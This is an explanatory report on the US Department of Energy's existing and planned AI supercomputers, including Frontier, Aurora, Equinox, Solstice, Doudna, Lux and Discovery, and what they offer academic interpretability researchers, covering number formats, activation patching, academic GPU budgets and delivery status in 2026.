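# The US Department of Energy's new AI supercomputers, the Genesis Mission and access for interpretability research

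## Energy Department supercomputers and the needs of interpretability research

The United States Department of Energy runs several of the world's largest scientific supercomputers. In 2025 it announced more supercomputers for artificial intelligence (AI), built with NVIDIA, Oracle, AMD and other companies. On 24 November 2025, a presidential order launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to join such computers into one platform for AI-driven science.

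Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a trained AI model by reading and changing the numbers it computes as it runs, are among those who might want time on these machines. Large AI companies do this work on their own hardware, but university groups and non-profits have to find hardware elsewhere. A government supercomputer seems an obvious option, though the department bought its existing machines mostly for other users.

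### The laboratories and their machines

The department owns 17 national laboratories, and outside organisations manage most of them under contract. Two of them, Argonne near Chicago and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, host the "leadership computing facilities", which run the department's largest machines for open science. According to the Department of Energy's *ASCR at 40 World Leading Computing Facilities*, researchers from government, universities and industry compete for time on these machines to work on "grand challenges". A third centre, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, has the narrower job of supporting the priorities of the six programme offices in the department's Office of Science, which funds basic research.

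Each centre had one flagship machine before the 2025 announcements. These supercomputers consist of thousands of servers, called nodes, connected by a fast network. GPUs, the processors that also handle most AI computation, do most of the arithmetic. The sizes below come from the centres' own guides: the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide*, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora Machine Overview* and NERSC's *Perlmutter Architecture*.

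| Machine | Centre | Maker | GPUs | GPU memory per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | HPE | 39,424 AMD MI250X in 9,856 nodes | 512 GB |
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel and HPE | 63,744 Intel Data Center GPU Max in 10,624 nodes | 768 GiB (about 825 GB) |
| Perlmutter | NERSC | HPE | 7,168 NVIDIA A100 in 1,792 nodes, plus 3,072 nodes without GPUs | 160 GB, or 320 GB in 256 of the nodes |

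Frontier and Aurora are exascale machines, able to do at least a billion billion calculations a second. They ranked third and fourth in the November 2026 TOP500 list, behind LineShine in Shenzhen and the department's El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026).

All this hardware was built mainly for simulation. The Department of Energy describes simulations as a way to study things that are too large, complex, dangerous, small or fleeting for experiment or observation. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora* (2024) lists more efficient aircraft, cosmology, climate change and new materials as research areas for the Aurora supercomputer, which opened to researchers in January 2025. The department also funded software for such machines through the Exascale Computing Project, a seven-year,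 $1.8 billion effort.

The plans for the older science machines also included AI, as a second use. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* lists the machine's purposes as large-scale modelling, simulation and AI, and a NERSC road map (2025) presents Perlmutter as an expansion of "Simulation, Learning & Data". The older science machines and the new AI machines therefore differ in degree.

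### Long numbers for simulation, short ones for AI

A computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits and rounds off whatever does not fit. FP64, the 64-bit format, keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, while FP16 keeps three or four. FP8 keeps fewer still, and an FP4 number can take at most 16 different values.

Rounding can make a simulation inaccurate. If a program adds 1 at each time step to a quantity that has reached 2,048, FP16 rounds the result back to 2,048, so the quantity never grows, however many steps the program runs. In FP64 this happens only above 9 quadrillion. Simulations take huge numbers of steps, each starting from the rounded result of the last, which is why *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026) calls FP64 a fundamental building block for accuracy and stability in scientific computing.

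Language models are more forgiving. Running one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, errors in the individual products partly cancel, and the end result is a ranking of possible next words that a small error seldom reorders. (There are limits. The Frontier guide advises users to avoid FP16 in machine learning and use BF16, another 16-bit format, because the MI250X turns the tiniest FP16 values into zero and this can make training fail.)

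Calculations can run much faster with shorter numbers. According to NERSC, one A100 does 9.7 trillion FP64 calculations a second, or 19.5 trillion on its special units for matrix arithmetic. In FP16, those units do 311.9 trillion, 16 times as many. A model's parameters, or weights, also take up a quarter as much memory in a 16-bit format as in FP64.

Chip makers have shifted their designs toward the lucrative AI market. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports that FP64 speed has fallen on recent NVIDIA and AMD GPUs while speed in the short formats keeps rising, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) names NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra B300 as a top chip with limited FP64. Scientists who run simulations have reason to worry about this, but a family of algorithms called the Ozaki schemes can work around it by breaking one FP64 matrix multiplication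 into many short-format ones and combining the results. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) therefore argues that fears of a split between AI chips and science chips are misplaced. Its argument covers programs dominated by matrix arithmetic, which many simulation codes are not. The dispute matters only indirectly for interpretability research, which uses the same short formats as the rest of AI. It concerns whether one machine can serve both interpretability researchers and simulation scientists well, and therefore how hard the two groups will have to compete for it.

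AI needs fast memory and fast connections between GPUs as well as fast arithmetic. The GPUs running a conventional language model have to read all of its weights from memory to produce each new word. The larger type of A100 in Perlmutter holds 80 GB and reads about 2,000 GB a second, so reading a full memory takes about 40 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic units are. When a model is too big for one GPU, several GPUs share it and have to exchange partial results at every layer. Two A100s in the same Perlmutter node can send each other 100 GB a second in each direction, while each network card carries 25 GB a second between nodes.

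"AI-ready" is a marketing term, but here it means that a machine has fast arithmetic in low-precision number formats, large and fast memory attached to its GPUs, and fast links between those GPUs. Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter partly meet this definition, but their GPUs have no arithmetic units for FP8 or FP4, and their links are slower between nodes than within them.

### What an interpretability experiment looks like

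*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that takes about a dozen lines of code. It uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, which means anyone can download and run the trained weights. The input is the phrase "The truth is the". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. After the last layer, it computes a score for every possible next token, and "truth" gets the highest score.

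The researcher can record the activations at any layer. In the example, the code then runs the same phrase, sets three of the activations at layer 16 to 10, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The model's next word is now "lie".

That is a striking result from three numbers, but it is weak evidence because the value 10 may lie well outside the normal range of those activations. If so, the experiment shows that they can flip the answer, but not whether they usually decide it. Activation patching avoids this problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on different text, so every value is one that the model produced.

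*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies the method to OLMo-2-13B, another open-weight model. One text says that an actor will see a student, then ends with "the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". A second, otherwise identical text has a linguist instead of an actor. The experiment copies the activations for one token at one layer from the linguist run into the actor run. If the answer changes to "linguist", the copied activations contained the person's identity. Copying changes the answer at the word for the person in early layers and at the final token in late layers, so the information moves from that word to the final token as the model processes the text.

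Experiments like this consist of many small runs. Testing every position in a 14-token text at every layer of a 40-layer model takes 560 runs for a single pair of sentences. Other methods need more computation. Training a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network that splits activations into parts people can interpret, requires recording the model's activations on a very large body of text.

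This kind of research cannot be done through a chat window. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. With such a system, the researcher in the Llama example could see the word "truth" and type a different phrase, but could not read layer 16 or write a 10 into it. Asking the model to describe its own internals would not replace this access. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a model can state in words how likely its second choice was, but nothing guarantees that the stated figure matches the one it computed. They conclude that a closed model is never sufficient for research on internal mechanisms, and that an open-weight model is only sometimes sufficient, because some questions also require the training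 data or code.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that worries about the most powerful models motivate much interpretability research, but those models are often proprietary. A public supercomputer can run any model whose weights are public, but its usefulness to the field is limited because it does not give researchers access to the others.

### How much computing academics have

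For open-weight models, then, access depends on having enough GPUs. The most-cited figures come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several nodes. 57% used GPUs to analyse models, the category closest to interpretability. Allen and Taufer still use the four-GPU and 85% figures in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026), which suggests that nobody has produced a better count.

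The sample was small, at fifty people recruited through Twitter, Slack or word of mouth, and those short of GPUs were perhaps the most likely to reply. But Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) got the same number with a different method. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, they examined conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models and found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46, so a few projects used far more. Only about one paper in six gave a GPU count, and when the team asked authors, 46% of those whose papers gave a count said they had used more GPUs than they published.

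A median of four GPUs could mean that researchers lack GPUs or that four are enough. Some evidence favours the second reading. In an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, respondents named talent as a limit on their choice of projects more often than computing. But people tend to plan projects around the machines they have, and this shows in interpretability research. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, although much more capable open-weight models were available. Small models are also easier to study, so hardware probably explains only part of this.

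Hardware does limit work on the largest models. Four 80 GB GPUs hold 320 GB, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format (140 GB) with space left for activations. A 530-billion-parameter model needs about 1,000 GB, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. That is more than most of the researchers in these surveys have access to, and more than any single node of Frontier, Aurora or Perlmutter holds.

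### Four possible obstacles

Four GPUs, the typical academic's share, is one node of Frontier, which has 9,856 of them. If the number of GPUs were the whole problem, the department could have solved it years ago. Four other things may keep interpretability researchers from making good use of its machines, old or new:

1. Software written for NVIDIA GPUs. The ten GPU types that Hao and colleagues found most often in papers all come from NVIDIA, while Frontier has AMD chips and Aurora has Intel ones.
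2. Too little memory in one place. A model that does not fit in a node has to spread over several, across the slower links, and the researcher has to make the experiment work on all the pieces.
3. Machines run in ways that do not suit the work. On a shared supercomputer, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, each researcher loads a separate copy of the model onto nodes reserved for that one project. Someone who wants to try a small change, look at the answer and try another would rather have a model already loaded and waiting.
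4. Rules on who may use them. Grand challenges and the priorities of the Office of Science were the tests for getting time on the existing machines, and a study of the inside of a language model may not obviously pass either.

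## The NVIDIA systems at Argonne and NERSC: Equinox, Solstice and Doudna

The largest AI machines the Department of Energy has announced use NVIDIA GPUs, which most AI researchers already write their software for. Argonne is due to get two, Equinox and Solstice, and NERSC is due to get Doudna, the successor to Perlmutter. Near the end of 2026, they were still mostly plans. Equinox had missed its original date, Solstice had never had one, and NERSC had scheduled Doudna to arrive at the very end of the year.

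### The October 2025 announcement

On 28 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a partnership between the Department of Energy, NVIDIA and Oracle. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) lists three phases. Oracle would immediately give the department's researchers time on its cloud. Equinox would follow with 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and then Solstice with 100,000 GPUs. Solstice would have almost as many GPUs as Frontier and Aurora together.

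The department said construction of Equinox would begin at once and that it expected delivery in 2026. NVIDIA (2025) expected the machine to be available in the first half of that year, and *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025) gave the same period for delivery. Nobody gave a date for Solstice. According to Marshall, the department did not detail the cost or respond to a request for comment.

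Both machines are meant mainly for building and running new AI models for science. The department wants researchers to train "frontier" models on them with Megatron-Core, NVIDIA's library for spreading training over many GPUs, and then run the trained models quickly with NVIDIA's TensorRT software. These models would be used in "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system plans and carries out steps of a research project. The machines would also connect to instruments such as the Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's X-ray facility. The department does not list the study of AI models themselves among these uses, though nothing in the list rules it out.

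Scientists outside industry may not get to use all 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA describes Solstice as a public-private project with "industry investments and use cases", and the department speaks of sharing computing power between government and industry.

The interim Oracle cloud was the only part of the deal that needed no construction at Argonne. It combines Blackwell GPUs with GPUs from the previous generation, Hopper. The department said scientists "from Argonne and across the country" would have access, but it did not say how many GPUs Oracle would provide, for how long, or how scientists could apply. Without those details, it is hard to count the cloud as a resource for anyone who does not already work with the laboratory.

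Argonne announced three smaller systems on the same day, under an existing partnership with NVIDIA, HPE and the technology firm World Wide Technology (WWT). Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* gives their makers and purposes, but no GPU counts or dates:

- Minerva, from WWT and NVIDIA, is for inference. A WWT executive promised "broad access" for the open science community.
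- Tara, which Argonne is acquiring with NVIDIA, is also for inference, in combination with the laboratory's simulation machines.
- Janus, from HPE and NVIDIA, is for training people in AI and supercomputing.

These systems got far less attention than Solstice. But an inference machine with broad access could matter more to interpretability research than one for training giant models, because interpretability experiments mostly consist of running a trained model.

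### What 2,200 exaflops means

NVIDIA gives a combined figure of 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for Equinox and Solstice. Frontier and Aurora each have a theoretical peak of about 2 exaflops (one exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops, is the exascale threshold). Most of this roughly thousandfold difference comes from counting different kinds of operations.

Dividing 2,200 exaflops by 110,000 GPUs gives 20 petaflops per GPU. NVIDIA's announcement does not state the number format. Porter's *NVIDIA Accelerates AI for Over 80 New Science Systems Worldwide*, a later post on the company's blog, reports that the Horizon supercomputer in Texas can deliver up to 80 exaflops in FP4 with 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, which is also 20 petaflops each. The 2,200-exaflop figure therefore assumes FP4, the shortest format these GPUs support.

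It almost certainly assumes "sparsity" as well. If half of a model's weights are zero in a fixed pattern, NVIDIA's GPUs can skip the multiplications by zero. NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as if the GPU had done them, which doubles the rating. Converge Digest's *U.S. Taps Dell and NVIDIA to Build Doudna Supercomputer* puts a rack of NVIDIA's next generation at 3.6 exaflops in FP4, or 3.3 times a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. That works out at about 15 petaflops per Blackwell Ultra. The ordinary Blackwell is slower, so it could hardly reach 20 without sparsity. NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200, the ordinary version, list 20 petaflops in FP4 with sparsity and 10 without.

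Few published models have weights set to zero in the required pattern. An interpretability researcher could create the pattern by setting half of a model's weights to zero, but that would change the model being studied.

A more realistic figure for this kind of work assumes a 16-bit format and no sparsity. Removing sparsity halves the speed, and so does each doubling of the length of the numbers, so 20 petaflops per GPU becomes 2.5. The total for all 110,000 GPUs is then 275 exaflops, an eighth of the headline figure. Each GPU is still about eight times as fast as an A100, and the two machines together are about 120 times as fast as Perlmutter.

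NVIDIA sometimes uses a lower figure. Porter says a system of Solstice's size provides 1,000 exaflops for training, or 10 petaflops per GPU, while the headline figure implies 2,000 exaflops. The 10 petaflops could be for either FP8 with sparsity or FP4 without it, and Porter does not say which.

None of these numbers is comparable with a TOP500 score, which is the speed a machine actually reached when solving a large system of linear equations in FP64. NVIDIA's 2,200 exaflops is a chip's theoretical rating multiplied by the number of chips planned. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* also warns against the comparison, and sets the figure beside El Capitan's theoretical FP64 peak of 2.7 exaflops. Horizon shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Porter calls it a "300-petaflop" system, presumably on a conventional measure, and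 its FP4 figure is 267 times as high.

The FP64 speed of Solstice is unknown because NVIDIA did not say which version of Blackwell it would contain. HotHardware names the GB200 and the GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) as the candidates. NVIDIA rates the GB200 at about 40 trillion FP64 operations a second per GPU and the GB300 at little more than one trillion. With the GB200, Solstice would have an FP64 peak of about 4 exaflops, well above El Capitan's. With the GB300, its peak would be less than a tenth of Frontier's. Porter's training figure assumes GB200 racks, which suggests but does not confirm that Solstice will use them. Both chips are about equally fast in 16-bit formats, so the choice would mainly affect demand for Solstice from simulation scientists.

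### Doudna

NERSC had arranged an NVIDIA machine five months before the Argonne announcement. According to Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (2025), Dell will build the new flagship on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, which combines a new processor, Vera, with Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. The machine is named after Jennifer Doudna, the Berkeley biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize for gene editing.

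Doudna's target is about ten times Perlmutter's performance, a figure that SiliconANGLE (2025) repeats. It can reach that with fewer than ten times as many GPUs, because each one is much faster than Perlmutter's A100s. Converge Digest described plans for a Rubin GPU with up to 288 GB of memory, nearly as much as the four GPUs in one of Perlmutter's larger-memory nodes combined.

Doudna will serve a broader range of research than the Argonne machines. NERSC has more than 11,000 users, and Porter lists fusion energy, materials science, drug discovery and astronomy among the fields that Doudna will support. Berkeley Lab expects it to handle long-established work such as molecular dynamics and geophysical modelling alongside AI training and inference. Its storage, from VAST Data and IBM, will be up to five times as fast as NERSC's current system and will come with performance guarantees for time-sensitive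 work. These guarantees help when, for example, a team running an experiment at another facility must analyse its data before choosing the next measurement. AI researchers will share the machine with these groups, much as they do on Perlmutter.

Doudna's procurement is also more conventional. It is the tenth in a line of NERSC systems, and its project name is NERSC-10. Dell will deliver the machine to a public centre, which will run it for its own users. At Argonne, companies are to invest in the computers and share the computing power. The department credits this model with bringing supercomputers online sooner. But scientists can guess fairly well how NERSC will run Doudna, because it has run many earlier systems, whereas Solstice has no real precedent at the department.

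Los Alamos National Laboratory will get two more Vera Rubin machines from HPE: Mission, for classified work on nuclear weapons, and Vision, for open science. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) puts their full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

### What had arrived by December 2026

| Machine | Maker | GPUs | Promised date | Status in December 2026 |
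|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox (Argonne) | NVIDIA and Oracle | 10,000 Blackwell | First half of 2026 (NVIDIA); 2026 (the department) | Late; still in planning at the end of June, with no known delivery since |
| Solstice (Argonne) | NVIDIA and Oracle | 100,000 Blackwell | None | In planning at the end of June |
| Minerva (Argonne) | WWT and NVIDIA | No figure in the announcement | None in the announcement | Unconfirmed |
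| Janus (Argonne) | HPE and NVIDIA | No figure in the announcement | None in the announcement | Unconfirmed |
| Tara (Argonne) | NVIDIA | No figure in the announcement | None in the announcement | Unconfirmed |
| Doudna (NERSC) | Dell | Vera Rubin; about ten times Perlmutter's performance | Late 2026 | Small early system on site since January; arrival of the full machine unconfirmed |

The best evidence on Equinox is a web page from its future host, Argonne National Laboratory. On 29 June 2026, *Next-Generation AI Systems* described both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". NVIDIA had expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, and the department had said eight months earlier that construction would begin immediately. The page may have been out of date, so work may have been further along. But it presents both machines as part of the Genesis Mission, so Argonne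 must have written or revised it after the October announcement, and probably after the presidential order of late November.

News from Oak Ridge supports this. On 20 November 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that Lux, a machine with AMD chips, was live and described it as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer. Lux had entered the TOP500 list at number 14 a few days earlier (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). If Lux was the first, Equinox was not yet in operation in late November.

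This is weaker evidence about whether any of the hardware has reached Argonne, because supercomputers can spend a long time in testing before they open. Aurora opened about a year and a half after Argonne finished installing it. Equinox should need less time, since Aurora used new and troublesome chips, while Equinox uses Blackwell GPUs, which were already running in many commercial data centres. Still, even if the hardware arrived in December 2026, outside users would probably have to wait until some time in 2027.

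Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle do not appear to have publicly announced Equinox's arrival or explained the delay. The system has clearly missed its first-half date. As of early December, the department's looser promise of delivery in 2026 also looks unlikely to be met.

Solstice has no target date and is a much bigger construction project than Equinox. Argonne plans to put Equinox in the existing building of its Leadership Computing Facility, but has said only that Solstice will be on its campus. Power is one likely reason. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so Solstice's 100,000 GPUs would need about 170 megawatts before cooling, more than four times what Aurora drew during its TOP500 run. Equinox would need about 17 megawatts. Solstice is therefore unlikely to open soon after Equinox.

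The evidence for Minerva, Janus and Tara is only indirect. The same Argonne page lists the laboratory's current systems that support the Genesis Mission: Aurora, an older machine called Polaris, and a service that lets researchers query language models. It does not list any of the three new systems. They may not have been running in June, or Argonne may not have counted them as part of the mission.

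Doudna has made the most visible progress. NERSC's *Berkeley Lab Takes Major Step Toward Doudna* reports that a smaller early access system, called Cech, arrived in January 2026. It lets NERSC staff and Dell practise assembly and installation and develop software. They were still installing it in March, when Berkeley Lab (2026) gave late 2026 as the date for the full machine. In November 2025, NERSC's director, Sudip Dosanjh, had also given the end of 2026, so the planned date had not changed over the winter.

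That schedule leaves little time to get the chips. Converge Digest reported that Vera Rubin would launch in the second half of 2026, and the Department of Energy said in July that Los Alamos would receive its first server with the Vera processor that summer, for testing. NERSC therefore had at most a few months between the launch of a new generation of chips and its deadline for a full-size machine. A delay into 2027 would not be surprising, and even if the machine is installed by the end of 2026, some of the 11,000 users might still have to wait for access.

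Until the new machines open, researchers who want NVIDIA GPUs at these two centres must rely mainly on Perlmutter and Polaris. Both use the A100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020.

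## The AMD systems at Oak Ridge: Lux and Discovery

Oak Ridge's Lux, a cluster of about 4,000 AMD GPUs, was running by mid-November 2026, apparently before any of the department's other new AI supercomputers, including Argonne's NVIDIA systems. The department announced Lux on 27 October 2025 together with Discovery, the successor to Frontier. Discovery should be far more powerful, but it is not due until 2028.

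### What Lux consists of

Lux uses the MI355X, a GPU that AMD had launched about four months before the announcement. Eight of them sit in each server, a standard HPE model. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, or OLCF, lists "4,000+ GPUs" in "500+ nodes", and its speed figures allow a closer estimate. It rates one GPU at 78 trillion FP64 operations a second (78 teraflops) and the whole machine at 317 petaflops. Dividing the second number by the first gives 4,064 GPUs, or 508 nodes. (AMD's own rating is slightly higher, at 78.6 teraflops, which would make it 504 nodes.) The other totals follow in the same way:

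| | One GPU | 4,064 GPUs | OLCF's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 1.17 million GB | 1.1 million GB |
| FP64 | 78 teraflops | 317 petaflops | 317 petaflops |
| FP8 | 5 petaflops | 20.3 exaflops | 20 exaflops |
| FP4 | 10 petaflops (AMD's rating) | 40.6 exaflops | 40 exaflops |

These are theoretical speeds, like NVIDIA's 2,200 exaflops for Equinox and Solstice, but NVIDIA's figure includes sparsity and AMD's do not. Without sparsity, the two Argonne machines would reach about 1,100 exaflops, compared with Lux's 40. In a 16-bit format, an MI355X does about 2.5 petaflops, the same as a Blackwell GPU. At that precision, Lux does about 10 exaflops, compared with 2.2 for Perlmutter and 25 for Equinox, if it arrives as planned.

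Frontier, in the same building, has more total 16-bit computing power than Lux and over four times as much GPU memory. AMD rates Frontier's MI250X at 383 teraflops in 16-bit formats, so its 39,424 GPUs add up to about 15 exaflops. But one Lux node has about 13 times the 16-bit speed of a Frontier node and four and a half times the GPU memory, and it also supports FP8 and FP4.

Each GPU has its own 400-gigabit Ethernet connection, which carries 50 GB a second, twice as much as a network card in Perlmutter. Lux uses Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard that adapts Ethernet to AI and supercomputing, whereas Frontier uses HPE's specialised Slingshot network.

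Each Lux node has more than 24 TB of solid-state drives, and users can also access Orion, Frontier's file system of over 600,000 TB. OLCF suggests that teams with time on both machines could run simulations on Frontier and train AI models on the results with Lux. The local drives could also store the activations needed to train a sparse autoencoder. Llama-3.1-8B computes 4,096 activations per token at each layer, which take up about 8 kilobytes in a 16-bit format, so one node's drives could hold one layer's activations for nearly 3 billion tokens.

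### From "early 2026" to November

The U.S. Department of Energy planned to have Lux in place by "early 2026" (*Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers*, 2025), but it was late. The department had presented Lux as the first example of a partnership model that would cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer "from years to months". A photo caption on OLCF's Lux page still gives the timing as "within the next six months", which looks like a leftover from the original announcement and would have meant by the end of April.

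Lux was still under construction in late July 2026. AMD expected funded projects to start in October, according to a statement that StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026) reprinted on 28 July. Some coverage made the machine sound finished, such as StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*, whose headline is in the present tense.

Lux entered the TOP500 list on 16 November, in 14th place with 220.79 petaflops, and Amir reported four days later that it was live. OLCF has also changed "will operate Lux" to "operates Lux" on its web page.

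The benchmark result is strong evidence that the hardware is complete and works as one machine. It is weaker evidence that users have access, because centres often run the benchmark before opening a new system, while they can still use every node for it. The October start is unconfirmed, since OLCF's Lux page does not give a date for the first project, but it would be surprising if projects were still far from starting in December.

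The reason for the delay is unclear. The MI355X was available to other buyers. The University of Cambridge had two systems with it on the June 2026 TOP500 list, according to StorageReview's *AMD Powers 4 of the Top 10 on the June 2026 TOP500* (2026). But the partnership did change. In OLCF's original announcement, *The next evolution in leadership-class artificial intelligence supercomputing systems*, Lux was going to use Oracle's cloud infrastructure. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes that all references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026 but gives no reason, and any link to the delay is a guess.

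Even so, Lux went from announcement to a measured result in just under 13 months, compared with about three years for Frontier, from May 2019 to May 2022.

### What 14th place measures

The TOP500's linear-equations test is called High Performance Linpack (HPL). Solving *n* equations with *n* unknowns takes about ⅔*n*³ arithmetic operations, and the score is that number divided by the time taken. Operators usually choose *n* large enough that the equations fill most of the machine's memory. Each coefficient takes 8 bytes in FP64, so Lux could hold at most about 12 million equations. At 220.79 petaflops, Lux would take about an hour and a half to solve them.

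Lux reached 70% of its theoretical FP64 peak. Frontier reaches about two-thirds of its peak, so Lux's result is normal. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists Frontier's score as 1.353 exaflops. That is about six times Lux's score, and Frontier has nearly ten times as many GPUs.

The ranking leaves out much of a machine's AI performance because HPL requires FP64 accuracy. Lux, for example, is 64 times as fast in FP8. A large AI machine can therefore rank low. With the GB300, Solstice could score below Lux despite having about 25 times as many GPUs.

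The HPL-MxP benchmark partly fixes this. It lets a machine do most of the work in shorter formats and then refine the answer to FP64 accuracy. On this test Frontier reached 11.4 exaflops and Aurora 11.6, according to HPE (2025), the reverse of their order on the main list. China's LineShine, first on the main list, came fourth on HPL-MxP in June 2026 with 7.92 exaflops. IT-Online links its modest gain over its main-list score to its lack of GPUs or other hardware for short formats.

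HPL-MxP still tests arithmetic speed. Solving linear equations takes around *n*³ operations on *n*² numbers, so a GPU can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Running a language model allows far less reuse, so it depends more on memory speed. An MI355X reads 8,000 GB a second, four times as much as the larger A100 in Perlmutter. That figure is more informative than Lux's rank for running language models.

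The rank also depends on who takes part, since entry is voluntary and most of the big commercial AI clusters are absent. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, reports that the November list had the fewest new systems in 33 years, as AI data centres absorbed new hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing power is equivalent to more than 15 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs, as cited by 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. Lux is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, less than 0.1% of that total.

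### Discovery

HPE will build Discovery on its next supercomputer platform, the Cray GX5000, with AMD's "Venice" processors and MI430X GPUs. The department chose the system through an ordinary competitive procurement. Delivery is due in 2028, and the first users are due in 2029. That gap is plausible given how long Aurora took to open after installation.

The announcements don't give Discovery's GPU count or its speed in exaflops, only a promise of "significantly greater performance than Frontier" in every part of the system. Electronics360 reports that Discovery will deliver far more output for about the same power as Frontier, which draws about 25 megawatts when running HPL. As a rough estimate, that would be enough for about 15,000 GPUs at the 1.7 kilowatts per GPU of a Blackwell rack, and the MI430X may well need more power than a Blackwell. Discovery will therefore probably have fewer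 GPUs than Frontier, and far fewer than are planned for Solstice.

Those GPUs will be unusual for their generation because they keep strong FP64 performance. FP64 circuits take up a lot of chip area, since the size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits. FP64 has 53 significant bits and the most precise common version of FP8 has four, so an FP64 multiplier needs very roughly 175 times as much space. AMD cut back on FP64 in the MI355X, which does FP64 matrix arithmetic at about half the speed of the MI300X from 2023.

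Discovery can't follow that trend very far, because it has to take over Frontier's work. OLCF's example uses for Discovery include nuclear energy, aircraft design and "digital twins" (simulated copies of real things, such as a patient's body) for medicine. AMD promises "full native FP64 precision", so the circuits would do FP64 calculations directly, without the Ozaki schemes. A weather or fluid simulation may gain little from those schemes, because most of its running time can go to work such as updating each point of a grid from its neighbours.

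AMD also has a commercial interest in this argument. *The Genesis Mission*, published by AMD, advertises "rich native support for FP64" as a strength of AMD's GPUs, and NVIDIA's GB300 is weak in that format. The argument still holds for many of Frontier's users.

The MI430X also has FP8 and FP4 units for AI, so a scientist could run a simulation and train a model on the results using the same GPUs. AMD says it has 432 GB of memory, 50% more than the MI355X, and uses a faster type called HBM4. Interpretability researchers would benefit from the memory and the low-precision formats but would have little use for the FP64 units.

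Discovery will keep Frontier's programming environment, so that existing codes need less rewriting, and a University of Delaware team was already helping to prepare for the machine in July 2026, according to UDaily's *UD team tapped to push next-gen supercomputer to its limits* (2026). LUMI-AI in Finland will use the same GPU, the MI430X, in 2027 (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*), so Oak Ridge will not be the first to find the chip's faults.

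### An existing product or a custom flagship

ORNL's page *The Genesis Mission* labels Lux "Rapid AI deployment for national priorities" and Discovery "The next leap in leadership class AI supercomputing". The two systems are very different purchases, but they share a budget of more than $1 billion in public and private money.

| | Lux | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | About 4,000 MI355X | MI430X, number not announced |
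| Type of purchase | Partnership with AMD, existing products | Competitive procurement, next-generation system |
| Original date | Early 2026 | Delivery in 2028, users in 2029 |
| Status in December 2026 | Running; start of funded projects unconfirmed | Planned; software preparation under way |

Ordering years ahead gives a laboratory some influence over the design and gives its users time to adapt their codes. This works well for simulation, since a good fluid-dynamics code can stay in use for decades. The wait is a bigger drawback for AI. Epoch AI estimates, again according to 翁, that the AI computing power added worldwide each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that pace continued for three years between order and delivery, a machine of fixed size would fall to about a sixteenth of its original share of new capacity.

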